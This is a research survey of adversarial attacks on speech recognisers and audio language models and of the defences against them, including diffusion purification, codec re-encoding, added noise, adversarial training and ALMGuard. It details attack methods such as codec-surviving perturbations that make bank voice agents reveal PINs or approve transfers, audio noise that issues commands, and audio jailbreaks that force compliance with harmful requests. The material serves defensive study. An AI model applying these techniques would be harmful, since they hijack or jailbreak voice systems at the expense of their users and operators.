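A diffusion purifier adds noise to a clip and then removes it in a series of reverse steps, and both stages rely on assumptions about the attack. The noise can mask the attacker's change only if the change is small by comparison. The reverse steps move the clip towards natural speech, which helps only if the attack has moved it away. An attacker can break both assumptions by generating a new recording of the same sentence. The new recording can differ from the original at every sample and still sound like it, and if it already resembles natural speech, the reverse steps have nothing to correct.

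Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such an attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*. A speech encoder turns the clip into a sequence of features that describe its sounds. The attack changes these features slightly, and a vocoder, which is a neural network, turns them into a new waveform. They optimised the attack, which is untargeted, on the small version of Whisper without taking any defence into account. The table gives that model's word error rate on LibriSpeech.

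| Attack | No defence | After AudioPure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 6.17% |
| Projected gradient descent | 61.06% | 8.38% |
| Prefix that mutes Whisper | 99.52% | 6.80% |
| Gradient attack designed to transfer between models | 78.84% | 42.38% |
| Changed features and vocoder | 75.43% | 70.86% |

AudioPure removed most of the effect of the ordinary attack and the muting prefix, but almost none of the effect of the resynthesised speech. People transcribed the resynthesised clips with an error rate of 5.47%, so the words were still intelligible. The vocoder did not cause the errors, because clips made without the attack objective had an error rate of only 6.6%. The attacked speech still produced an error rate of 78.23% after being played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded on smartphones, compared with 7.45% for clean speech.

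The attack in the fourth row adds an ordinary perturbation to the waveform, yet more than half its effect survived AudioPure. Liao and colleagues used the strongest settings for each attack that met a minimum sound quality. Purification can therefore fail against additive perturbations too, if they are strong and transfer well.

### Attacking the front end, and retraining it

A speech tokeniser is the front end that turns sound into the codes or vectors a language model reads. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, attacked this stage with a perturbation that moves the internal representations of several speech encoders, including Whisper's, away from those of the clean clip. Because the encoders react to similar changes, the perturbation also works on systems the attacker never examined. It raised the word error rates of three commercial recognisers on English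 speech from at most 3% to between 30% and 72%.

This attack adds noise rather than resynthesising the voice. The noise is plainly audible, at about 18 decibels below the speech, and listeners rated the sound quality 3.01 out of 5. Slightly stronger random noise left Whisper's error rate at 1.3%.

| English clips | Whisper | VibeVoice |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Attacked, no defence | 125.9% | 103.9% |
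| Attacked, after Denoiser | 96.8% | 42.9% |
| Attacked, after DeepFilterNet3 | 114.0% | 37.8% |
| Attacked, after AudioPure | – | 21.6% |

Denoiser and DeepFilterNet3 are standard speech enhancement models, and VibeVoice is an open-source recogniser. AudioPure was the best defence tested, but its 21.6% error rate should be compared with the 37.8% and 42.9% for VibeVoice, not with Whisper's 96.8%. Whisper was harder to protect at least partly because the attackers had used its encoder to make the perturbation. Even with AudioPure, about one word in five was wrong, although the attack was not optimised against that defence. Some of those errors come from AudioPure itself, which raised VibeVoice's error rate from 3.9% to 8.7% on clips with only random noise.

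Zhang and colleagues argue that the tokeniser itself has to be robust, and they trained one called ROSETok. It is built like a neural codec, with an encoder, a quantiser and a decoder. It learns to reconstruct clean recordings from speech with added random noise. Its encoder also learns to match Whisper's internal representation of the clean recording, which pushes it to preserve the words. They then fine-tuned a second version on 2,000 clips attacked with their own method.

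To compare tokenisers, they trained a small language model on clean speech encoded by each one and tested how well it identified the intent of spoken commands. Higher scores are better.

| Tokeniser | Clean | Random noise | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok, trained on random noise | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, fine-tuned on attacked clips | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

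StableToken, an earlier tokeniser built to withstand noise, lost almost none of its score under random noise but nearly two-thirds under the attack. ROSETok did much better. Its 62.4 result is more informative than that of the fine-tuned version, which had trained on the attack used in the test. Neither result covers an attacker who computes gradients through ROSETok.

This protection requires far more computation and retraining than a filter. Zhang and colleagues trained the first version on about 96,700 hours of speech using eight data-centre graphics cards. A company could not simply place ROSETok in front of an existing audio language model, because it would have to train the model to use the new representations. Fine-tuning on attacked clips also lowered the score under random noise from 92.9 to 89.3, which matters because most users' recordings will contain ordinary noise.

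## Audio compression as a defence, 2020–2026

A codec (short for coder–decoder) shrinks audio by discarding the parts its designers expect listeners not to miss, then rebuilds a similar sound from the rest. Perturbations often lie in the discarded parts, because attackers also look for changes that people won't notice. As a defence, compressing and decoding a clip takes little computation and, unlike a new speech tokeniser, requires no retraining.

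Much online audio goes through a codec even when nobody is using compression as a defence. Roh and colleagues point out that messaging apps convert voice notes to Opus, internet calls use Opus or an older telephone codec, and streaming services convert uploads to AAC or MP3. An attacker who targets a model through one of these services therefore has a reason to plan for compression.

### MP3 and the sounds listeners do not miss

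MP3 uses few or no bits for sounds below the threshold of hearing. In *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020) tested whether MP3 compression would therefore remove an adversarial perturbation from speech. Earlier work had tried several codecs on a system that recognised only a few keywords. Andronic and colleagues used ESPnet, an open-source recogniser for full sentences, and trained four versions of it on about 130 hours of English speech, with the speech compressed at a different MP3 level for each version.

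Their attack took a single gradient step and altered the Mel spectrogram instead of the waveform, so they had to turn the altered spectrogram back into audio before applying compression. The table gives character error rates. The clean recordings are in the format each recogniser was trained on, and the last column uses MP3 at 24 kilobits per second (kbps).

| Training audio | Clean | Altered spectrogram | Rebuilt as sound | Rebuilt, then MP3 |
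|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 17.8% | 70.5% | 62.2% | 57.4% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 18.8% | 72.3% | 64.0% | 58.4% |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 18.6% | 71.8% | 63.1% | 56.5% |
| MP3, 24 kbps | 20.2% | 69.0% | 60.5% | 55.3% |

For the recogniser trained on uncompressed audio, rebuilding the sound lowered the error rate by 8.3 percentage points, and MP3 compression lowered it by another 4.8. More than half the characters were still wrong. Roh and colleagues later overstated this result when they wrote that the work showed MP3 stripping perturbations from audio.

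MP3 also made harmless recordings harder to recognise. When Andronic and colleagues added a low rumble 30 decibels quieter than the speech, the same recogniser's error rate was 17.9%, about the same as for clean speech. After MP3 compression it was 25.3%, an increase larger than the reduction MP3 achieved on attacked speech. With background voices 10 decibels below the speech, compression raised the error rate from 35.8% to 48.2%. The 20.2% in the table's last row suggests that training on compressed audio avoids most of these added errors.

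The experiment was a poor test of the original idea because the perturbations weren't hidden below the threshold of hearing. In most of the rebuilt clips, they had more energy than the speech. MP3 compression might have disrupted a quieter perturbation more, but Carlini and Wagner had already shown in 2018 that an attacker can create one that survives MP3 compression if they accept that it will be louder.

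### How a neural codec rounds sound

A neural codec learns from recordings what to keep, instead of following a fixed model of hearing. Its encoder turns each short frame of sound into a vector, a quantiser replaces the vector with entries from learned codebooks, and a decoder turns those entries back into sound. Prescott and colleagues studied three such codecs, called EnCodec, DAC and Mimi. All three use residual vector quantisation, in which each codebook describes the error left by the one before it:

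qₖ = the entry in codebook k nearest to rₖ, and rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − qₖ.

Here r₁ is the encoder's vector. The decoder receives the sum q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N, where N is the number of codebooks in use.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers. The first codebook contains (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4), and the second contains (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The table shows how these codebooks encode a clean vector and two perturbed versions of it.

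| Vector from the encoder | Nearest in codebook 1 | Remainder | Nearest in codebook 2 | Sum sent to the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: (3.2, 0.3) | (4, 0) | (−0.8, 0.3) | (−1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Slightly perturbed: (3.3, 0.5) | (4, 0) | (−0.7, 0.5) | (−1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| More strongly perturbed: (3.3, 0.9) | (4, 0) | (−0.7, 0.9) | (0, 1) | (4, 1) |

The slight perturbation disappears because it doesn't change which entries are nearest. The stronger one changes which entry is chosen from codebook 2, so the decoder receives a change more than twice as large as the attacker's. If the codec used only codebook 1, it would output (4, 0) in all three cases. That would remove both perturbations but represent the clean vector less accurately, so a defender has to choose how many codebooks to keep.

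The number of codebooks also sets the bitrate. Each codebook has 1,024 entries, so identifying one entry takes 10 bits. At EnCodec's 75 frames a second, each codebook adds 750 bits a second. Six codebooks therefore use 4.5 kbps and 32 use 24 kbps, compared with 384 kbps for uncompressed 16-bit audio at EnCodec's sampling rate of 24 kHz.

### Noise played to an audio language model

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, tested EnCodec and two simpler treatments as defences on Qwen2-Audio, an open audio language model with a Whisper encoder. Their attack was a two- or four-second burst of noise optimised to make the model output "Hey Qwen", "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" or "Hey Qwen, send money to X". When they supplied the noise as a file, the model output the exact target sentence in all ten responses they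 sampled for each setting.

They then played a four-second noise through a laptop's loudspeaker, recorded it with a phone and gave the recording to the model. The noise never worked when it was made without preparation for playback and re-recording, but it worked every time after they optimised it over random time shifts, background noise and missing frequency bands. Instructing the model to ignore background noise did not help as a defence.

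They tested three defences that the attack was not designed to withstand. The first changed the sampling rate. The second, spectral gating, estimated the noise level at each frequency and turned down any sound that didn't rise clearly above it. The third encoded the clip with EnCodec and decoded it again. The table shows how often the model still output "Hey Qwen".

| Treatment | Original file | Phone recording |
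|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling rate × 0.8 or × 1.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling rate × 0.4, × 0.6 or × 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Spectral gating, 25% to 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Spectral gating, full strength | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 1.5 to 12 kbps | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 24 kbps | 50% | 0% |

EnCodec stopped every attempt except half of those made with the original file at the codec's highest bitrate. At that bitrate it uses 32 codebooks, which evidently preserve enough detail for some of the attack to survive. Every treatment that had any effect disrupted the phone recording more easily than the file. Playing and recording the noise had presumably already weakened it, so a small further change was enough to stop it.

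This is thin evidence for a defence. The tests used only the shortest of the three sentences, and the percentages describe repeated responses to what appears to be a single noise. Sadasivan and colleagues did not measure how the treatments affect ordinary speech, which matters especially for the sampling rate. Raising it loses no information by itself, so the failure at × 1.4 suggests that the model received the sound slowed down, as it would a user's voice.

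Sadasivan and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows about a treatment could include it in the optimisation. They had seen this with time shifts, which stopped a noise only if it had not been optimised to withstand them. In the preprint, they concluded that simple changes to the audio can counter such attacks in the real world. In the published version (Sadasivan and colleagues, 2026), they write that the changes counter the attacks "partially", and only if the attacker is unaware of them.

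### How many codebooks to keep

Prescott and colleagues measured transcription instead of a single phrase, and used many more clips. They passed the 1,000 clips from their control experiment through different codecs. The perturbations in these clips were made at ε = 0.001 without accounting for any codec. The PESQ scores, which estimate sound quality, are for the clips made for Whisper.

| Codec | Whisper, word error rate | wav2vec 2.0, word error rate | PESQ |
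|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% | 4.12 |
| MP3, 8 kbps | 19.6% | 17.5% | 1.50 |
| Opus, 4.5 kbps | 19.2% | 16.7% | 1.39 |
| EnCodec, 4.5 kbps | 10.5% | 5.7% | 2.47 |
| DAC, 4.5 kbps | 11.1% | 6.3% | 2.93 |
| Mimi, 4.4 kbps | 8.9% | 5.2% | 3.33 |

The neural codecs lowered Whisper's error rate to between 9% and 11%, compared with 5.25% on clean, uncompressed speech. MP3 and Opus helped Whisper less and made wav2vec 2.0 worse, since they damaged the speech more than the attack had.

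The comparison fairly tests compression at similar bitrates, but it puts MP3 and Opus at a disadvantage as defences. Roh and colleagues give the bitrates of real services as 16 to 192 kbps. At those rates, these older codecs would damage speech less, but they would probably also remove less of the perturbation.

Prescott and colleagues also varied the number of codebooks from 2 to 32. The codec damaged the speech itself when it used very few, and preserved more of the perturbation when it used many. Whisper's error rate was often lowest in between, so it seemed that a defender could find the best setting by experiment.

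### An informed attack that hardly made progress

To test this against an attacker who knows the codec, Prescott and colleagues began with the standard method, which uses the straight-through approximation for the codec and averages over slightly noisy copies of the clip. These tests used 500 of the 1,000 recordings. The table gives Whisper's word error rate.

| Codec | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 |
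|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 59.2% | 104.7% | 107.5% |
| Opus | 21.9% | 32.6% | 55.1% |
| EnCodec | 7.1% | 11.2% | 24.7% |
| DAC | 7.0% | 8.7% | 16.1% |
| Mimi | 7.0% | 10.8% | 23.2% |

The neural codecs' low error rates in these figures reflect a failed optimisation as much as a strong defence. At ε = 0.005, the informed attacker caused fewer errors than the uninformed one did at ε = 0.001, although an attacker with more knowledge and a limit five times higher should never do worse. Prescott and colleagues checked the loss that the attack was meant to raise and found that it had barely changed.

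Treating the codec as the identity function was an adequate approximation for MP3, probably because MP3's output follows the original waveform closely. If an attacker raises a sample, MP3 will usually output a higher value at that point. With a neural codec, raising one sample may leave every codebook choice, and so the output, unchanged, or it may switch a choice and alter a whole stretch of sound. The approximation therefore gives the attacker gradients that don't predict how the codec's output will change.

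Prescott and colleagues replaced the abrupt choice of one entry with a weighted average of all entries in the codebook. The weight of entry eⱼ is

wⱼ = exp(−|r − eⱼ|² / τ) / Σᵢ exp(−|r − eᵢ|² / τ),

where r is the vector to be rounded and τ is a "temperature" that controls how sharply the nearest entry dominates. The codebook example shows why this helps. The clean remainder was (−0.8, 0.3). With τ = 1, its nearest entry, (−1, 0), gets 66% of the weight and (0, 1) gets 24%. For the slightly perturbed remainder, (−0.7, 0.5), the weights are 55% and 37%. The real codec makes the same choice both times, so the attacker would see no effect. The weighted version reveals that the perturbation is moving towards the point where the choice switches, and the gradient leads the attacker there.

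The attack gradually lowers τ from about 1 to 0.1, which brings the weighted version closer to the real codec. At τ = 0.1, the entry nearest to the clean remainder has more than 99.9% of the weight. Only the attacker uses the weighted version, and the final test runs the real codec.

This attack moved the loss much further and generally produced the highest error rates of the three at ε = 0.005. The increase was largest with few or moderately many codebooks, which had seemed the best settings only because the attacker didn't know how to get through the codec. Adding codebooks now mostly left the error rate unchanged or lowered it, with exceptions such as DAC in front of Whisper.

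Coarse rounding may even help an informed attacker. In the example, a perturbation that switched a choice more than doubled in size, and a codec with few codebooks has no later ones to correct the jump. Prescott and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also used the same fixed schedule for τ with every codec, so a better tuned attack could do more damage. All their attacks tried only to cause errors. Making the system output a chosen sentence despite the codec could be harder, and they leave that to future work.

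### Perturbations made inside a codec

Roh and colleagues approached compression from the other side. A codec has to preserve the sounds it was built to represent, so they made their perturbation out of such sounds. Their attack, CodecAttack, runs a clip through EnCodec's encoder to get a sequence of vectors z. It adds a perturbation δ to these vectors, not to the waveform, and the decoder D turns the result into sound. The attack solves

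minimise L(f(C_b(D(z + δ))), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where f is the audio language model, y is the output the attacker wants, and C_b is Opus compression at a bitrate b. The bitrate changes at random from step to step, so the perturbation has to work at all of them. The attack uses the straight-through approximation for Opus and leaves out EnCodec's quantiser, so the vectors can take any value. The limit ε applies to EnCodec's vectors and isn't comparable with a limit on samples.

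The experiments imitate three uses of audio language models. In the first, a customer calls a bank's voice agent, and the attacker wants the agent to reveal a PIN or approve a transfer. In the second, the attacker wants a system that screens job interviews to recommend a weak candidate. In the third, the attacker wants a music service to label an AI-generated or copyrighted track as acceptable. An attack succeeds if the attacker's exact words appear in the model's output.

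For comparison, Roh and colleagues perturbed the waveform directly, using the same training on Opus and about the same amount of noise. The next table shows success rates for Qwen2-Audio on 50 banking requests.

| Opus bitrate | Perturbed in EnCodec's vectors | Perturbed in the waveform |
|---|---|---|
| 16 kbps | 10% | 2% |
| 24 kbps | 44% | 18% |
| 32 kbps | 50% | 16% |
| 64 kbps | 80% | 24% |
| 96 kbps | 86% | 22% |
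| 128 kbps | 88% | 26% |
| 192 kbps | 88% | 26% |

CodecAttack's average success rate from 64 to 192 kbps is 85.5% for this model and use. The paper's abstract gives the same figure as the average over all three uses and three models, but averaging the reported Opus results at 64, 128 and 192 kbps over every model and set of clips gives about 71%. That is still a high success rate through a widely used codec, but it varies a great deal. The following table shows success rates at 128 kbps for Opus and for AAC, which was not used to train the attack.

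| Clips | Qwen2-Audio: Opus | AAC | Qwen2.5-Omni: Opus | AAC | Audio Flamingo 3: Opus | AAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking requests | 88% | 2% | 82% | 66% | 48% | 0% |
| Interviews in English | 88% | 8% | 84% | 76% | 36% | 0% |
| Interviews in Mandarin | 29% | 21% | 21% | 21% | 25% | 8% |
| Music, AI detection | 100% | 85% | 93% | 65% | 98% | 65% |
| Music, copyright | 100% | 89% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 78% |

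AAC stopped nearly all the attacks on English speech for two of the three models, but far fewer of those on music. Roh and colleagues explain that loud bass in music masks low-frequency perturbations, so AAC keeps them. In speech, the perturbation has to sit at higher frequencies, where AAC removes more of it. The attacks tested against AAC were trained on a different codec, and more might succeed if AAC were added to the training. Training on the codec did help attacks survive Opus. On one of the music tasks, none of the perturbations trained without compression survived Opus at 32 kbps or below, compared with up to 60% of those trained on Opus.

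### Why the perturbations survive

Roh and colleagues attribute CodecAttack's success to its concentration of energy at low frequencies, where codecs spend most of their bits. CodecAttack has 88.4% of its energy below 4 kHz, compared with 70.1% for the waveform attack. This is largely due to EnCodec's decoder, since even random changes to its vectors produce sound with more than 90% of the energy below 4 kHz. Optimisation then moves more of the energy below 400 Hz, where codecs are most accurate. Within any one frequency band, Opus distorts the two attacks' perturbations about equally.

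This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. If Opus defeated the waveform attack by removing its high frequencies, the attack should recover as the bitrate rises and Opus removes less. Instead, its success rate stayed between 22% and 26% from 64 to 192 kbps. The attack may have been weak even before compression. Sadasivan and colleagues controlled the same model every time with perturbed waveforms, although they used five times as many steps and didn't need to preserve anyone's speech. Running the waveform attack without compression would show how much of the gap is due to the codec and how much to a search that works better on EnCodec's vectors.

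### What the attacker needs

The perturbations are easy to hear. In the speech clips at the main setting, the speech had about four times the energy (6 decibels more) of the difference between the altered and original recordings. The clips scored about 1.7 on PESQ, close to the 1.59 that Prescott and colleagues measured for their loudest perturbation. The words stayed intelligible by a standard estimate. Halving ε raised the PESQ score to about 2.6 but lowered the attack's success rate on banking requests through Opus at 128 kbps from 88% to 60% for Qwen2-Audio and from 82% to 28% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Roh and colleagues accept this trade-off as unavoidable because a perturbation must occupy frequencies that matter to listeners to survive a codec.

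Audible noise is a bigger problem for a musician who uploads a distorted track to evade a copyright check than for an attacker who calls a bank's voice agent. People are supposed to enjoy the track, whereas the bank may have no one listening to the call. Roh and colleagues judged that the music kept its character and was not obviously corrupted to a casual listener, but that judgement did not come from a listening test.

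The attacker also needs the weights of the target model. Perturbations made for one of the three models did not work on the other two. Each perturbation took about eight minutes to compute on a data-centre graphics card. Long outputs were harder to force. In a small test with three music clips, targets of up to eight words worked at nearly all bitrates, while targets of 32 words failed. A company that runs an open model unchanged is exposed to this attack, while one that keeps its model private has some protection until someone finds a version that transfers between models.

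The time an attack takes per clip may not remain an obstacle for long. In *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026) trained a network that perturbs DAC's vectors in a single pass, taking less than 7 milliseconds per clip. The perturbations made a speaker verification system accept a chosen false identity in 99.8% of attempts and a classifier of one-word commands output a chosen wrong word in 77.7%. Both tasks are easier than making an audio language model output a chosen sentence. Bhattacharya and colleagues did not test whether the perturbations survive compression.

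Roh and colleagues also did not test CodecAttack against a neural codec used as a defence. They repeated the attack with Mimi and DAC in place of EnCodec, but only to create the perturbations, and then compressed the clips with Opus, MP3 and AAC as before. They therefore have no direct evidence for their statement that the attack survives neural re-encoding. This gap matters because EnCodec was the most effective treatment in the tests on Qwen2-Audio. A perturbation of EnCodec's own vectors might survive re-encoding with EnCodec, but the attack skipped the quantiser, which rounds small changes away. Re-encoding with a codec of a different design, which Roh and colleagues suggest as a way to detect their attack, might be even harder to survive.

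### What compression still stops

A neural codec is a useful defence against an attacker who made a perturbation for the model without the codec and sends it unchanged. In Prescott and colleagues' tests, it removed most of the transcription errors without any training on attacked clips. It also seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Whisper's error rate was about 7% under the informed attack that barely progressed, so the codecs alone probably add less than two percentage points to its 5.25% error rate on clean speech.

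The faintest attacks should be the easiest for compression to disrupt. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) changed each 16-bit audio sample by at most 3 steps to make speech models produce long, useless replies, which ties up the computers that run them. Two open models reached the limit of 1,024 tokens in 84% and 87% of attempts, while their normal replies averaged about 200. Random noise had no such effect. Cheng and colleagues did not design the perturbation to survive compression, and its maximum amplitude was a tenth of that at which neural codecs undid most of the damage to Whisper. Re-encoding the audio would probably disrupt the attack, unless the attacker accepts a louder perturbation.

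A codec can also be used to detect attacks, so harmless clips lose no quality. In *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) scored each recording before and after re-encoding and treated a large difference as a sign of attack, much as WaveGuard does with transcripts. DAC worked best of the 15 codecs they tried and outperformed seven earlier detectors. An attacker who knows about the detector has to keep the two scores close together, and the smooth version of the codebooks would help with that too.

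Re-encoding can interfere with other safeguards. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested detectors of synthetic speech on audio from seven neural codecs and found that performance fell sharply, even among detectors built to withstand ordinary distortion. Many speech generators produce their output with a codec's decoder, so some detectors had learned to treat traces of a codec as evidence of a fake. If a service re-encodes every call before checking for cloned voices, the check may fail or flag real customers. The service should run the detector on the incoming audio and give the re-encoded copy only to the speech model.

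## Changing Mel frequency bands in audio language models, 2024–2026

A defence for a speech recogniser is meant to preserve or restore the one correct transcript of each clip. An audio language model trained to refuse harmful requests also has to decide whether to answer. An attacker who wants it to comply can leave the spoken request clear, because the perturbation only has to change that decision.

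Comparing transcripts, as WaveGuard does, is of little use here because the words can stay the same whether or not the perturbation survives. A text filter applied to the transcript could still catch the request. The defender can also make the model refuse without recovering the original sound, an option that a recogniser doesn't offer. Feng and colleagues therefore distinguish purification from "defensive activation", in which the defender adds their own signal to trigger the model's safety training.

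### Perturbations that make a model comply

In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) built four models that answer spoken questions and trained them to refuse harmful ones. They then attacked the models with projected gradient descent, using 360 recordings of people reading harmful questions. They tried to make each model begin its answer with words such as "Sure, here is how to rob a bank", because a model that starts this way tends to continue.

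When the attacker had access to the model's weights, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, using perturbations about 60 decibels weaker than the speech. Random noise at that level produced harmful answers for at most 5% of the recordings, even with three tries per recording. Perturbations made for one model worked on another about 10% of the time.

In *AdvWave*, Kang, Xu and Li (2024) attacked publicly available models. One of them, SpeechGPT, rounds sound to codebook entries, which blocks the gradient, so they first searched for a sequence of entries that made the model comply and then for a sound that the encoder would turn into that sequence. They left the speech unchanged and added a short noise after it, shaped to resemble an everyday sound such as a car horn. The table shows how often a language model judged the answer harmful.

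| Model | Plain spoken request | With AdvWave |
|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 5.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5% | 88.4% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 52.3% | 75.1% |

LLaMA-Omni answered more than half of the requests without any attack, so even a perfect purifier would leave its rate at about 52%.

Kang and colleagues also report a 99.4% success rate against the speech interface of GPT-4o, compared with 8.2% for plain requests. That attack used no perturbation; a language model reworded each request up to 30 times, and a synthetic voice read it out. Filtering the sound can't stop such an attack, because it relies on persuasive wording.

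### Adding random noise

Peri and colleagues defended their models by adding random noise to every clip. This is randomised smoothing with a single noisy copy and no vote, so it takes almost no computation but gives no guarantee. They tested harmless use on a separate set of 100 questions. The table covers the three models that were first trained to transcribe speech, and gives the noise level relative to the speech.

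| Language model inside | Attack success: no noise | −60 dB | −30 dB | Helpful answers: no noise | −60 dB | −30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 90.9% | 8.1% | 0.6% | 42% | 35% | 30% |
| Mistral | 93.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 79% | 70% | 71% |
| Mistral, extra safety training | 93.9% | 5.8% | 2.2% | 81% | 73% | 69% |

Noise about as weak as the perturbation stopped most of the attacks. A likely reason is that the attack ended at the first harmful answer, so each perturbation was only just strong enough to work. Carlini and Wagner's faintest perturbations were fragile in the same way in 2018.

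Peri and colleagues describe the effect on helpfulness as minor, but the models lost between 7 and 12 percentage points. The damage from noise at −60 decibels is surprisingly large, and with only 100 questions, some of the loss may be chance. Still, all three models became less helpful at both noise levels.

Adding noise can weaken a model's refusals. When Peri and colleagues added noise to recordings that SpeechGPT had answered safely, it gave a harmful answer to about 20% of them in at least one of three tries. Developers should therefore check how noise affects their model before relying on it as a defence.

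An attacker who knew about the defence succeeded much more often. With noise 24 decibels below the speech, the informed attack on the Flan-T5 model succeeded 68.2% of the time. Its perturbations were only 10 decibels weaker than the speech, whereas perturbations 60 decibels weaker had been enough without the defence. As with Dompteur, the defence mainly forced attacks to be louder. The attack stopped after 100 steps, and Peri and colleagues expect that a longer one could succeed more often.

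### Training the model on attacks

The main alternative to changing the input is adversarial training, which changes the model. Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025), in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, alternated between two kinds of training pass:

- In one pass, they attacked the current model with each harmful question, using an agreeable opening as the target. They then trained the model to refuse the attacked clip.
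- In the other, they trained it to answer harmless questions, so that it would not learn to refuse everything.

They used about 4 hours of synthetic speech for the harmful questions and up to 150 hours for the harmless ones. They tested each finished model with a 50-step white-box attack. The table gives the share of safe answers to 66 harmful questions.

| Training | Small model (0.8 billion parameters) | Large model (3 billion) |
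|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 4.5% | 12.1% |
| Ordinary safety training | 7.6% | 48.5% |
| Adversarial training, all harmless data | 19.7% | 71.2% |
| Adversarial training, a third of the harmless data | 33.3% | 60.6% |

Without an attack, the large model gave safe answers to 97.0% of the questions after ordinary safety training and to all of them after adversarial training. Under attack, the small model remained much less safe than the large one. It also did worse when trained on all the harmless data than on a third of it, possibly because it overfitted.

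The large model gave 15 more safe answers out of 66, but the reported rates of safe answers are probably too high. A language model judged the answers, and in a comparison with human labels it identified only 65% of the unsafe ones. If it missed the same share here and labelled no safe answers as unsafe, the large model's true rate would be about 56%, not 71.2%.

Alexos and colleagues criticise input-processing defences for making models less useful, but they don't report how helpful their own models remained on harmless questions. Adversarial training also requires attacking every harmful example in each round, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. A company that only wants to protect an existing model may prefer not to change its weights.

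### ALMGuard: a fixed signal that prompts refusal

*ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a universal perturbation, like the prefix that mutes Whisper, but the defender trains it to make the model refuse jailbreaks. Jin and colleagues assume that safety training leaves "shortcuts" in a model, meaning input patterns that reliably prompt a refusal.

ALMGuard changes the Mel spectrogram, because changing the waveform did more damage to harmless use. It solves

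minimise the average of L(f(M + m · δ), r), subject to |δ| ≤ 0.5 for every value,

where f is the audio language model, M is the spectrogram of a jailbreak clip and δ is the added signal. The mask m is 1 in the chosen frequency bands and 0 elsewhere. The target r is always "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request."

For training, Jin and colleagues attacked each of 50 harmful requests in three ways. Each model gets its own signal, 30 seconds long to match Whisper's input. After training, the defender adds the same signal to every clip. This single addition causes almost no delay.

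ALMGuard's limit of 0.5 allows large changes if, as seems likely, it applies to Whisper's scaled values. Whisper's front end divides the base-10 logarithm of the energy by 4, so a change of 0.5 in the scaled value is a change of 2 in the logarithm. ALMGuard could then raise or lower the energy in a band by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels. A change that large could easily damage the speech, so the choice of bands matters.

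### Choosing the bands

For each band f, Jin and colleagues compute two average gradients over all frames. One, gₛ(f), measures how strongly a small change in the band affects the loss for refusing. The other, gₐ(f), measures how strongly it affects the loss for transcribing the speech. The band's score is

s(f) = gₛ(f) / (gₐ(f) + c),

where c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mask keeps the k bands with the highest scores. For three of the four models tested, k was 48 out of 128.

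Suppose there are only three bands and k is 2. The numbers here are invented, and c is small enough to ignore.

| Band | Refusal gradient gₛ | Transcription gradient gₐ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 |

The mask keeps bands B and C. It leaves out band A, which has the most influence on refusal, because changing it would also disrupt the words. B and C together have a refusal gradient of 0.32 and a transcription gradient of 0.052, while A and B together have gradients of 1.10 and 0.45. Choosing B and C over A and B therefore reduces the influence on refusal by about 70% and the risk to transcription by almost 90%.

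The example also shows a weakness in the scoring. Band C scores highest even though changing it hardly affects refusal, because changing it affects transcription even less. Jin and colleagues found that most real bands have little effect on either loss, so some of the 48 chosen bands may resemble C.

On Qwen2-Audio, a signal in all 128 Mel bands raised the word error rate on ordinary speech from 6.85% to 26.85%, while the masked signal raised it only to 8.70%. The average success rate of the three training attacks was 14.4% without the mask and 16.6% with it. Adding the transcription loss to the training objective instead of using a mask still left a word error rate of 24.73%.

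However, this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the ratio, because changing 48 bands should do less damage than changing 128, regardless of which 48 are chosen. Jin and colleagues don't report the natural control, a signal trained in 48 random bands.

### How well ALMGuard worked

ALMGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 41.6% to 14.6% over all six attacks tested. The paper's abstract gives an average of 4.6% over four models for advanced attacks, but that figure is for AdvWave alone.

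Three of the attacks manipulate the sound: AdvWave, a variant called AdvWave-P that spreads a perturbation over the whole clip, and a universal prefix. The other three work through language. One repeatedly rewords the request, one uses persuasion, and one supplies written examples of harmful answers. Jin and colleagues used AdvWave, AdvWave-P and the reworded requests in training.

The baselines include adding random noise, smoothing the waveform, and resampling it to 14,000 samples a second and back. Two others add text, either a reminder to behave responsibly or two examples of refusals. The table gives success rates averaged over the four models.

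| Defence | AdvWave | AdvWave-P | Universal prefix | Reworded | Persuasion | Harmful examples | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 68.5% | 29.3% | 39.1% | 41.2% | 18.3% | 41.6% |
| Random noise | 15.0% | 22.4% | 15.4% | 35.5% | 42.9% | 21.2% | 25.4% |
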